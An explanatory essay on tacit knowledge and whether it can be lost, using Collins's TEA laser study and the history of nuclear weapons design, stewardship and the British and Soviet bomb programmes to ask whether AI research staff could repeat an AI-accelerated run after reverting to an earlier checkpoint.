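# Tacit knowledge in AI research teams and whether it can be lost

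## What tacit knowledge is and how it is detected

Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Philosophers and sociologists have studied it since the 1950s, often by asking how experimental technique passes from one laboratory to another. The subject also has practical importance in AI research. Suppose a developer lets its AI systems do most of the research for some months, and progress goes far beyond what the staff could manage alone (an accelerated run). The developer then stops, deletes the newest models or locks them away, and returns to a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from before the run. The staff still remember which ideas the systems tried, which of them worked, and roughly how good the results were, but could they repeat the work without the systems?

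A training run is the computation that produces a model. It begins with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have random values. Software feeds the network data in batches, measures how far its predictions miss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this for weeks or months in the largest runs. It saves checkpoints along the way, so that a crash loses hours of work and not the whole run. Later stages train the model further on examples of good answers or on tasks that a program can score. Textbooks explain these steps, but the choices around them take judgment. Before the run, someone has to settle the size of the network, the mix of data and the rate at which the weights change, mostly from small experiments that may not predict what happens at full scale. During the run, someone watches the error and decides whether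 a sudden jump will pass or the run should return to the last checkpoint. Afterwards, someone has to judge whether a higher test score reflects a better model or a flaw in the test. A team can easily record what it chose, but it is much less clear that it can record how it knew what to choose.

### Two definitions

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but cannot explain how. He concluded from such cases that even explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, because somebody has to understand a written rule and apply it, which would mean that no archive is enough by itself.

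Much of what a reader brings to a technical document is common knowledge in the field, so no single laboratory's closure would endanger it. Whether a team could lose its know-how depends on the knowledge that is local to that team. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* offers a definition that suits this question. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that someone can formulate in words or symbols, so documents and computer files can store it and pass it on to strangers. Tacit knowledge is whatever people have not fully formulated this way, and perhaps cannot, so impersonal means never transfer all of it.

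Explicit knowledge that exists in many copies will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit skills decay without practice and can die out when no new generation learns them from the old. Because no set of instructions is sufficient to recover a lost skill, relearning it may be as hard as learning it was the first time. It may even be impossible to tell whether the old skill has returned. For example, archaeologists have taught themselves to make stone tools, but nobody can be sure that they strike the flint as Paleolithic people did. MacKenzie and Spinardi used this reasoning to argue that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

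### The laser that would not work from paper

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) provides the best-known evidence that tacit knowledge matters in a modern laboratory. Harry Collins, a sociologist then at the University of Bath, studied attempts to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc, so the laser uses very short pulses fired across the axis of the beam. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had such a laser running early in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories, two in government and five in universities, that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

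The laser was a good case to study. It cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would own, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was also easy to recognize. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people moving between laboratories. Collins counted twelve such transfers among the British and North American laboratories he studied. Four involved a long stay, for example by a visiting fellow or a student, and nearly all relied on some earlier connection. In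 one case, a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone who worked for the same institution as the source. One visit was often not enough, and builders who failed after returning home telephoned or went back.

Three other failures are more informative. In two, respondents described trying to learn from a middleman who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself. In the third, a British group outside the sample built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work or explain why, and gave up.

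Part of the problem was that the successful laboratories did not know which features mattered. A scientist at Origin looked at another laboratory's laser and saw that its success depended on the inductance of the transformer (its resistance to rapid changes in current), which people at the time thought insignificant. Only experience allowed him to see this. Collins gave Physics Today a simpler example. The circuit diagram was correct but did not give the length of the lead between the capacitor and the top electrode. Builders who had visited a working laser kept the lead short by mounting the heavy capacitor near the electrode on an awkward metal frame. Builders who had only the diagram stood the capacitor on the bench, the sensible place for it, which made the lead too long and its inductance too high.

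Laboratories could also pick up mistakes through contact with each other. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated the loss from not knowing this at perhaps six months and £2,000.

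Less of this knowledge was tacit than the usual summary of the study suggests. The laboratories were competing, and a member of Origin told Collins that a published article never contained enough to let anyone else build the device. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. These people were withholding knowledge they could have put into words. In 1974 Collins described the early articles as little more than priority claims, but in 2021 he remembered the journals as having held very good information about how to build the laser. The later account makes the failures look like stronger evidence of tacit knowledge than they were. The middlemen and the dead copy are harder to explain by incomplete publication, but they amount to only three anecdotes.

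### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In a book of 2010, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided the subject up, and the division helps with cases like these.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not, either because they want to keep it to themselves or because it has not occurred to them that anyone would need it. The length of the capacitor lead is an example, since one sentence was enough to record it once somebody had noticed it. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, as with riding a bicycle. A physiologist might one day fully describe how a cyclist balances, but reading the description would not teach anyone to ride. Collective tacit knowledge, which nobody yet knows how to write down, belongs to a community, as the sense of what counts as correct speech belongs to the speakers of a language. Taber, reviewing the book, reports Collins's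 view that this kind of knowledge sits in society and that individuals live off it like parasites.

Relational, somatic and collective knowledge can all be lost through neglect, but in different ways. Relational knowledge disappears when the people who have it leave before anyone has asked them the right question. Documentation can prevent this if it covers things that seem too obvious to mention. Somatic skill fades in each person who stops practising, and documents do little to help. Collective knowledge can survive the departure of any one member, since the others carry on and train a replacement, but it does not survive the break-up of the group. Machine learning requires little manual skill, so relational and collective knowledge are the kinds to look for there.

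### Doing the work and talking about it

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans drew another distinction that bears on the staff who watched the accelerated run. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do, without being able to do it. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may learn to answer questions about an experiment much as a physicist would, yet still be unable to run one. People cannot acquire interactional expertise from books alone; they need long conversation with people who have the skill. Managers of large scientific projects rely on it, as do referees who judge work outside their own specialty.

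A researcher who spends months reading what AI systems report and questioning them about it might be able to explain the results well and spot a bad proposal, yet be unable to produce the next result themselves. An interview would not reveal this gap, because someone with interactional expertise can talk fluently about the work without being able to do it. To detect it, one would have to see whether the researcher could do the work without the systems.

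### Two ways of finding it

Since people cannot list their tacit knowledge, researchers infer that it exists, and they have mostly done so in two ways.

One way to detect tacit knowledge is to ask experts how they do what they do. If they perform reliably but cannot state the rules they follow, this suggests that their skill is partly tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories and heard a great deal about judgment that no computer program could replace. But experts who have never stated their rules may never have tried to, and they may benefit from being thought irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the designers' testimony may have reflected a wish to argue against a ban on nuclear tests. They reply, fairly, that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the laboratories'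 computer specialists did not claim explicit rules were enough, though they had some reason to.

The other way is to see whether competent people can reproduce a result from documents. This doesn't rely on what experts believe about themselves, but attempts can fail for many reasons. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon besides knowledge, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, and institutions that can run a large construction project. A programme that lacks any of these will struggle however good its documents are. Even when knowledge is missing, it isn't always tacit. It may be in a secret report or in the ordinary literature of another field. MacKenzie and Spinardi allow that the first bomb builders may have lacked only explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, although they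 interpret the history differently. They also decline to use the length of a weapons programme as a measure of difficulty, because urgency, resources and equipment all affect it.

A delay in repeating a result is, by itself, weak evidence of tacit knowledge, because it can have other causes. Western laboratories took about twenty years, until the summer of 1999, to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which expresses how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes "at least some" of the delay to tacit knowledge. Distrust also contributed, though nobody can say how much of the delay each cause explains. Western scientists doubted the Russian figures until the two sides made the measurement together.

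Replication also needs an agreed test of success, which existed for the laser. Collins told Physics Today that when he studied early gravitational-wave detectors, he found physicists arguing over whether a working detector should detect anything at all, so repeating the experiment could not settle who had the skill. Parts of AI research have a clear test, since anyone can see whether the training error fell. It is much harder to check whether a team has chosen a promising line of research.

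### Where know-how sits and what it means to lose it

A team's know-how can be in its people, its documents, its code and equipment, or its trained models. Code and equipment are a separate category because they let people use skills they do not have. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the line between explicit and tacit knowledge moves as engineers build skills into machines, and anyone can now buy a computer that does calculations that once took rooms full of people. Likewise, a training program can contain a setting that someone found by long trial and error. The setting keeps working after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, at least until the hardware changes and someone has to choose again.

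Trained models may not fit the definition of tacit knowledge given earlier. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) discuss systems such as AlphaProof, in which a learned network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and an exact checker tests the result. They argue that these systems still have a tacit component despite the checker, because the network's weights hold a sense of which steps are worth trying that nobody can state. This is an interpretation, not a measurement, but if it is right, it conflicts with MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that what people cannot formulate they also cannot store or copy impersonally. Weights are stored in a file, so a developer can copy this knowledge perfectly, or delete it, without being able to put it into words. Going back to an earlier checkpoint deletes it from the weights, one of the four places, and leaves the other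 three unchanged unless the developer clears them too.

"Lost", too, can mean several things:

- Nobody can do the task now, though surviving people and documents might be enough to teach it again.
- What survives is not enough, and someone would have to reinvent the technique. This is the sense in "uninvention".
- People can still do the task, but it takes them longer or costs more than it used to.

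Halting a run could cause the first of these in an afternoon if nobody but the deleted models could do the work. The staff would not necessarily have to reinvent anything, since their notes and code might preserve most of what they need. Reinvention need not be slow either. Collins does not rule out that someone could reinvent the TEA laser without reading about it, and he mentions that one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version.

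## Nuclear weapon designers and the argument that the bomb could be uninvented

Sociologists have worked out the idea of reinvention most fully for nuclear weapons, where most people assume it could never apply. One group of prominent American defence scholars compared the discovery of these weapons to the discovery of fire and wrote that "it cannot be undone". MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that in principle it could. Their case, which they later reprinted as the book chapter quoted above, comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

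1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. Tacit skills decay when people stop practising them.
3. If no new practitioners learn the skills from the old ones, the skills die out.
4. So after a long enough halt in design and production, perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent them, even with the old documents and hardware to hand.

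MacKenzie and Spinardi spent most of their effort on whether weapon design really depends on tacit skills, since it follows fairly directly from what tacit knowledge is that such skills decay without practice and disappear unless someone learns them. They claimed that the bomb could be uninvented only in an "important (though qualified) sense", and they took no position on whether a halt of two generations was likely or desirable. They did think something similar could happen by accident, because a country might keep its weapons, stop testing them, and gradually lose the judgment it needs to look after them.

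The argument that the bomb could be uninvented doesn't depend on secrecy. The American government published a history of the bomb project in 1945, and in the late 1970s a student found a mistakenly declassified report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. By the late 1980s, someone had published an illustrated coffee-table book on the subject. If written knowledge were enough, the only serious obstacle to building a bomb would be getting the uranium or plutonium.

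### From the idea to a working bomb

Some of the physicists who started the wartime project thought that building an atomic bomb would be easy once the material was available. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory for this reason. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. The idea behind the bomb was essentially complete when Robert Serber lectured to the laboratory's first recruits in April 1943. Enough uranium or plutonium had to be brought together, fast enough, for a chain reaction to grow before the material blew itself apart.

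Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site. There were also surprises, most of them practical. The physicists had expected the military to supply a suitable gun for firing one piece of uranium into another, but no such gun existed. The other design, implosion, used a shell of explosive to squeeze the material from all sides, and nobody had ever needed to cast explosives so precisely. Implosion is also a problem in fluid flow, and the Los Alamos physicists approached it too formally until Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience of such problems, gave them simple ways of thinking about it.

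The wartime history shows that building a bomb took more than nuclear physics, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that it took tacit knowledge. Some of what the laboratory lacked was explicit knowledge that nobody had yet discovered. For example, it had to abandon its plutonium gun in 1944 after learning that plutonium from reactors emitted far more stray neutrons than the early samples had.

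The opening of a second American laboratory in 1952, at Livermore in California, comes closer to a test, because by then the explicit knowledge existed. Its staff could read what Los Alamos had written if they had clearance, but few of them had ever designed a weapon, and the two laboratories got on badly. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed. The first left the tower under the bomb standing. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955. But it had chosen an untried fuel instead of copying Los Alamos, so the failures may have been due more to ambition than to missing skill. Britain and the Soviet Union did try to copy an American bomb, and they found it hard too.

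### What designers could not write down

By the late 1980s weapon design had become routine, and some designers found it dull. Computers did the calculations, using programs (the designers call them codes) of 100,000 to 1,000,000 lines. If designers had made their knowledge explicit anywhere, it should have been in these codes.

The staff MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said they had not. All codes involve approximations. One designer said that nobody could even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them. Another thought that the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. The designers trusted the codes least on the primary, the fission bomb that sets off the fusion stage of a hydrogen bomb. Modern primaries rely on boosting, in which a small amount of fusion fuel strengthens the fission reaction. Boosting begins only once the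 bomb is exploding, so it is hard to study in a laboratory. Designers therefore adjusted their codes to fit the results of past tests, and sometimes a code gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. They considered a new prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it.

Designers filled the gap with judgment, by which they meant a feel for which parts of a code to trust and for how a weapon would respond to age, temperature or small variations in manufacture. A newcomer who already knew the physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee thought there were about fifty good designers in the country, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another counted about seventy. Senior designers passed on their judgment by working alongside junior ones and reviewing their work.

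One designer had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and had failed, because "It's too dynamic". This testimony is striking, but it is not clear what it proves. The designer may have failed because practitioners cannot say what they know, or because the subject changes faster than anyone can write about it. In the second case, the book would be out of date but still useful to someone starting again after a long halt.

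The factories' specifications had similar gaps. For one warhead, workers had to clean a metal surface before bonding another metal to it, and no instrument was as good as the human eye for telling when the surface was ready. Parts often arrived with small scratches, and throwing them all away would have cost too much. The factories sent reports on these parts to the laboratories, and Livermore's designers judged 150 to 200 of them a month for each type of weapon. The specifications had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical product, so people in the factories learned to supply the missing details.

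Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and they had a professional interest in being irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised another problem, which applies even to honest witnesses. The armed forces wanted small, light warheads, which pushed designs "near the cliff", where a slight change can stop the primary from igniting the fusion stage. Everyone involved agreed that these designs needed experienced judgment, but they disagreed about whether larger, cruder ones did. The interviews are therefore good evidence about the weapons the United States keeps, but weaker evidence about the weapon a country starting from nothing would build.

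### Why the explosions mattered

A test explosion provided data for the codes, but it also showed whose judgment was good. People cannot prove they have a tacit skill by explaining it, and in a meeting a confident designer may sound much like a competent one. Designers faced harsh internal competition to get a test. One told an anthropologist that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over the reaction to their ideas. After a test, designers seldom disagreed about whether the device had exploded as predicted.

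Even after a test, designers could disagree about why the bomb performed as it did. The explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, and a designer cannot put sensors inside the bomb without stopping it from working. The measurements are therefore mostly totals, such as the energy released, and several different models may account for the same total. A designer could build a working bomb from a wrong model and not discover the error until conditions changed.

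Something like this happened during the voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. Some senior staff left towards the end of it, and those who remained came to rely more on their calculations. One interviewee recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After the pause, the laboratories ran an underground test to check how weapons were affected by the decay of tritium, the form of hydrogen used in boosting. It showed that they had severely underestimated the problem, and it cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. Three years is far too short for a skill to die out, but the laboratories had lost their sense of how far to trust their calculations, and they did not notice until they tested again.

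Designers expected a longer test ban to be worse. In 1993 Los Alamos marked its fiftieth anniversary by gathering 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future. One feared that too many people would be willing to certify new or modified weapons on little or no data. Another suggested that without tests the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons altogether, and the record of the meeting contains no objection.

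### What would make reinvention easier

MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons for thinking that reinvention would be easier than the original invention.

The world is unlikely to forget that a nuclear bomb can be built, whatever happens to the people who build them. Anyone starting again would also know roughly how hard the task is. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, had to pursue two materials and two designs at once because nobody knew which would work, but a later programme could choose one of each.

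Other industries also keep some of the skills alive. Nuclear power stations employ people who handle uranium and plutonium and who can calculate how neutrons behave in them. Arms makers and mining companies employ people who know how to shape an explosion. Computers help too, and by the 1990s ordinary ones were as powerful as those the weapons laboratories used in the early 1970s. But equipment can't fully replace skilled people. Iraq bought a great deal of equipment for its own programme and was still short of them.

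The third reason is that there may be an easier route. Every well-documented programme since 1945 seems to have treated its first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with enough nuclear material could make a much cruder bomb using ordinary equipment. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, stressing how many kinds of experience the group would need. As far as anyone knows, no group has tried to make such a bomb.

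If these concessions are right, a long halt would mostly make a new bomb slower and more expensive to build. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, and suggested that in a disarmed world with good inspection, the delay might be long enough for others to discover the attempt. Such a delay would help keep the peace, but the halt would still cause a much smaller loss than the comparison with extinct crafts implies.

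### After the last test

The United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in 1992 and has not resumed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, the government also turned from designing new warheads to partly refurbishing existing ones, and funded better ways to judge their condition without testing. This programme is called stockpile stewardship. Staff take warheads apart, measure how the materials have aged, and run experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They put the results into simulations, which they check against data from the old tests. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces report separately on whether the country needs to test again.

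Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who had studied the laboratories for years, divided their history into a "charismatic", a "routine" and a "virtual" period. By the virtual period the work had changed, and staff were asking how to interpret test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s, and how to convert old two-dimensional codes to three-dimensional ones for a new kind of supercomputer.

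George Miller, who worked in both periods, designed weapons at Livermore in the 1970s and was responsible for more than a dozen tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed him in 1990. In 1992 he told Congress that further limits on testing would be imprudent until the laboratories found ways to prevent "the erosion of nuclear weapon expertise and judgement". He later became Livermore's director. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, Miller (2025) concludes that the laboratories have found those ways and that the country does not currently need to test.

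One of his reasons is that confidence in the weapons always came from experts weighing several kinds of evidence, and in his view it still does. Tests never had the role outsiders imagine, because there were too few for reliable statistics and the laboratories almost never tested a weapon in the state in which the military would use it. He also thinks the experts now understand more. Their computers are ten million times more powerful than those of thirty years ago. Designers used to adjust their codes separately for different tests, sometimes even within one family of designs. A single simulation can now match the tests of a broad category of warheads, often with little adjustment.

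Miller's best example is a puzzle from the 1960s. When Livermore's designers simulated past tests, the results seemed to violate the conservation of energy. Nobody could explain this during the remaining decades of testing, but the stewardship programme later solved it. If that is right, researchers working after testing ended learned something that their predecessors had not learned from decades of tests.

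Miller's change of mind deserves some weight because he had argued the other side in public. But he also helped to create stockpile stewardship, so he is no more disinterested now than he was in 1990. Most of the programme's successes are classified, and he says the last broad outside review was in 1999 and calls for a new one. Other officials agree with him, but they too have run the programme. Marvin Adams, then in charge of weapons programmes at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the stockpile, told reporters that experiments without a nuclear explosion could supply the information the agency needed, according to Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*.

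Mark Schneider, the critic Miller was answering, believes the weapons have become less reliable, and he compares stewardship to putting an aircraft into service without a test flight. Before 1992, designers could settle a disagreement with an explosive test, but nobody can settle this one that way. The experts who say explosive tests are unnecessary are also the people whose judgment such a test would have checked.

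### Coordination as a skill

A nuclear weapon depends on designers and on people who know about metals, explosives, electronics, machining and computing. None of these groups can fully follow what the others do, so no single person, not even the best designer, knows how to make a whole weapon. Getting the groups to work together is a separate skill, which can be called transactional knowledge. A designer doesn't need to know how to machine plutonium, but has to know what to ask of the machinists and how much to rely on their answer.

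The scratched parts illustrate this. Someone in the factory had to recognize that a scratch might matter and describe it usefully to a designer hundreds of miles away. The designer had to decide whether the part would do, without knowing everything about how the factory had made it. Neither could have handled the problem alone, and an expert designer would not have been much help to a factory that had never worked with one.

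The need for coordination makes uninvention more likely in one way than the designers' testimony suggests, because a weapons complex that depends on relations between groups could stop functioning while all its specialists were still alive and competent. But it also makes uninvention less likely in another way, because the knowledge is spread beyond a few dozen designers who will all retire at about the same time. Many of the other groups can go on practising their skills without nuclear tests, and if one working relationship breaks down, people can build another. After 1992 the laboratories reorganized around simulation and non-nuclear experiments, and if Miller is right, their knowledge changed instead of vanishing.

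If a country instead closed its whole weapons complex and the groups dispersed, nobody would be left to practise or teach the coordination. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, considers how a state might make disarmament hard to reverse. He treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a large system, along with its materials, institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

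The laboratories stayed open and adapted, but someone who can tell whether a forty-year-old warhead still works may not be able to design a new one. A laboratory could get better at assessing old warheads and worse at designing new ones, and its staff would have little reason to notice until somebody ordered a new weapon.

### Designer experience by 2026

That order has now come, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is developing two warheads, the W87-1 and the W93, that go beyond refurbishing old ones. Few of the people who designed weapons in the testing era can still be working. A designer who joined a laboratory at 27 and completed five to ten years of training before the last test would be at least 66 in 2026. The NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) reports strong hiring but says that new staff take a long time to qualify and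 that lost experience is difficult to replace. The agency needs its experienced staff to train newcomers while keeping up with current work. It also runs the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, partly to give staff practice in skills that their regular work does not fully exercise.

Miller defends stewardship but writes that "exercising the skills necessary to make major modifications has atrophied". He considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories, because the people making judgments about the stockpile may not know the limits of their knowledge. He thinks a few demonstration tests would not help, since they would probably succeed and make everyone even more confident. A long programme of difficult designs, in which failure was allowed, would teach humility, but he considers it unnecessary and too expensive.

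Miller is more worried about production. In 1974 he took over a design group whose first attempt at part of a new bomb had failed in a test. In about four months, the group developed a completely new design, had it manufactured and tested it successfully. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration said it expected to deploy the W87-1 warhead in the early 2030s. A test device is much less than a finished warhead, so the comparison exaggerates how slow the work is now. Miller attributes the speed of 1974 to close cooperation between government, laboratory and factories, a willingness to take risks, good tools, and people who had authority over the work they were responsible for. Much of this list concerns how groups work together, and he believes the weapons complex has drifted away from these conditions. He doesn't blame the lack of tests for today's slowness.

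Others close to the laboratories describe the same weakness. *From Stewardship to Transformation*, published by Livermore's Center for Global Security Research in December 2025, explains that the government reshaped the weapons complex for stewardship after the Cold War and did not renew its ability to design and produce new weapons at scale. At a forum with Livermore's director and the head of the company that runs the Kansas City component plant, the speakers described specialized skills that had become scarce and production capabilities they now had to recreate, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?*. The best-known case is Fogbank, a classified warhead material that the country had stopped making.

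The American experience since 1992 is only a partial test of the uninvention argument. Thirty-four years is less than two generations, and the laboratories never closed. They kept their records, continued recruiting, and had new staff study real weapons under people who had taken part in tests. Under these conditions, the laboratories seem to have become better at assessing weapons, but their ability to make major changes to a weapon declined because hardly anyone was asked to make them.

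## Britain and the Soviet Union rebuild the first bomb

Britain's effort to build the atomic bomb again shows more about the difficulty of starting over than the American laboratories' experience after 1992, because those laboratories kept both their records and their people. About twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the war, went home without their papers, and then tried to build the same bomb. Of the well-documented cases, theirs is the closest to that of staff who watch AI systems do fast research and later have to repeat it themselves. The Soviet Union copied the same bomb with a detailed description but nobody who had worked on the original.

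### A manual written from memory

The British joined the American project under an agreement of August 1943. Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, counts 19 of them at the laboratory, while MacKenzie and Spinardi count more than 20. Two of them, Otto Frisch and Egon Bretscher, each led a group, and others contributed to the explosives work and the calculations. William Penney, who later ran the British bomb programme, calculated the detonation height for the attacks on Japan and helped predict the blast damage.

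The partnership ended soon after the war. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with its allies. Piccolo notes that the British could no longer see even the reports they had written. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb, and the last British scientist left Los Alamos that April.

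Former members of the mission helped to compile a "working manual" from memory, which they hoped would let Britain duplicate the American bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". The most useful contributor was Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist from Germany who was also a Soviet spy. Reporting on the project had given him an outstanding memory of it, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers out of the laboratory. Because of his spying, the manual probably contained information that twenty scientists would not otherwise have remembered.

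The team could list the bomb's components clearly and explain the principle behind it, but they knew much less about how to make one. The mission's members had worked in many parts of Los Alamos but not all, and their knowledge of production was patchy. They remembered some convenient tricks for handling plutonium, but their knowledge of its metallurgy was "sketchy", and none of them knew how to make the vessels for melting it. They also had to work out how to make and handle another radioactive material that the bomb needed, and to repeat many experiments because the numerical results had stayed in America.

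Only some of this knowledge was tacit. The experimental results were explicit, and a box of reports would have replaced them. Reports would also have helped with the metallurgy, but probably less, because someone still had to learn to do the work.

### What it cost Britain

In November 1944 the first plans for a British atomic research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The two totals are not quite comparable, because the 1944 plans covered only one research establishment and were written more than two years before the government decided to build a bomb. But weapons work alone came to need more than twice the staff the planners had expected for reactors and weapons together.

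That is still only about a third of the 3,000 technical staff Los Alamos had by the end of its wartime growth. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, and Los Alamos was developing two kinds of bomb in a hurry. Even so, the British may have saved much labour by knowing what they were trying to make.

The British ran into practical trouble even in areas where they felt confident. Some parts would not keep their shape however the team made them. Other work needed new techniques, which the women on the production staff had to practise until they could do them reliably. The team wanted to keep to the American design for "the safe feeling" of making something that had already worked, but it changed the design in 1950 and again in 1951. It made the first change for safety, because the British did not want a bomber to take off with a complete weapon on board, as the Americans had allowed. Some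 of the extra work came from wanting a different bomb, so a perfect memory of Los Alamos would not have prevented it.

The final year was rushed, and the British team solved serious problems only at the last moment. Britain tested its bomb successfully off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, more than five years after deciding to build it, whereas the whole American project had taken about three.

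It would be easy to put the difference down to lost know-how, but Britain had several other reasons to be slow:

- It had to produce its own plutonium. The two reactors built for this started up in October 1950 and June 1951, so a British bomb of any design could hardly have been ready much before 1952.
- It was short of money, people and materials. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, describes an economy in collapse after American wartime aid suddenly stopped, and a government that was still paying for troops and a navy around the world.
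- Other parts of the government had different priorities and resisted releasing skilled staff.
- American help never resumed on the scale Britain hoped for. A later agreement allowed some exchange of technical information, but it became controversial in Washington once the Americans learned that Britain meant to build weapons. The exposure of Fuchs in February 1950 ended any remaining chance of a joint programme.

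The reactors set the earliest possible date for the bomb, so the five years are weak evidence of how much the team had forgotten. The rush at the end is better evidence. If the manual had made the weapons work easy, the designers would have finished early and waited for plutonium, but they needed nearly all the time they had. The gaps in British knowledge certainly meant more staff and effort, but it is unclear whether they also delayed the bomb.

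### The Soviet copy

No Soviet scientist had worked at Los Alamos, and nobody from the American project joined the Soviet one. But in the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton, who led the work on the Soviet bomb, and a few trusted colleagues received a detailed description of the American weapon, which Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

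When Khariton named the 70 people he wanted for his new laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. Engineering gave them the most trouble, because the scientists had little idea how to organise production. In 1948 the laboratory brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General Dukhov, as Khariton's deputy. The bomb worked in 1949, four years after the description arrived. It was very close to the American one but not identical.

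Khariton had a reason to play down the help he got from a spy, and the American designers had a reason to play up their own judgment. Brown gives Fuchs more credit and thinks his spying largely explains how the Soviet Union could test a bomb as early as 1949. The two accounts are compatible, because Fuchs's description and the published American history gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. This saved them from expensive dead ends but spared them much less of the work on the approach they chose.

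Repeating an experiment also doesn't prove that the first report of it was inadequate. A team working from stolen papers has reason to check them, because they may be wrong or planted. If only a handful of people could read the papers, everyone else had to work things out for themselves. The four years also include the time it took to build a nuclear industry, under a government that gave the project very high priority.

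Pakistan's bomb programme may help separate the effect of know-how from that of material supply. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. If those reports are right, Pakistan for a time had both the design and the material it needed, yet the gift seems to have had little effect on its progress. American officials said that the Pakistanis needed several years to master the design. One remarked that having a "cookbook design" did not mean you could bake the cake at the first attempt. This is better evidence for tacit knowledge than the Soviet case, but it is second-hand and concerns a secret programme.

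### Livermore and the first tests

The American laboratory at Livermore had no such obstacles, because it could use the national stock of material and Los Alamos's files. It began in September 1952 with about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, roughly half of them early-career physicists. Livermore's first director recalled that Los Alamos behaved correctly towards the new laboratory and gave it some technical help. But Los Alamos staff resented the criticism from Livermore's founder, Edward Teller, and felt they had not been given proper credit for the first hydrogen explosion, so the two groups did not find it easy to work together in person.

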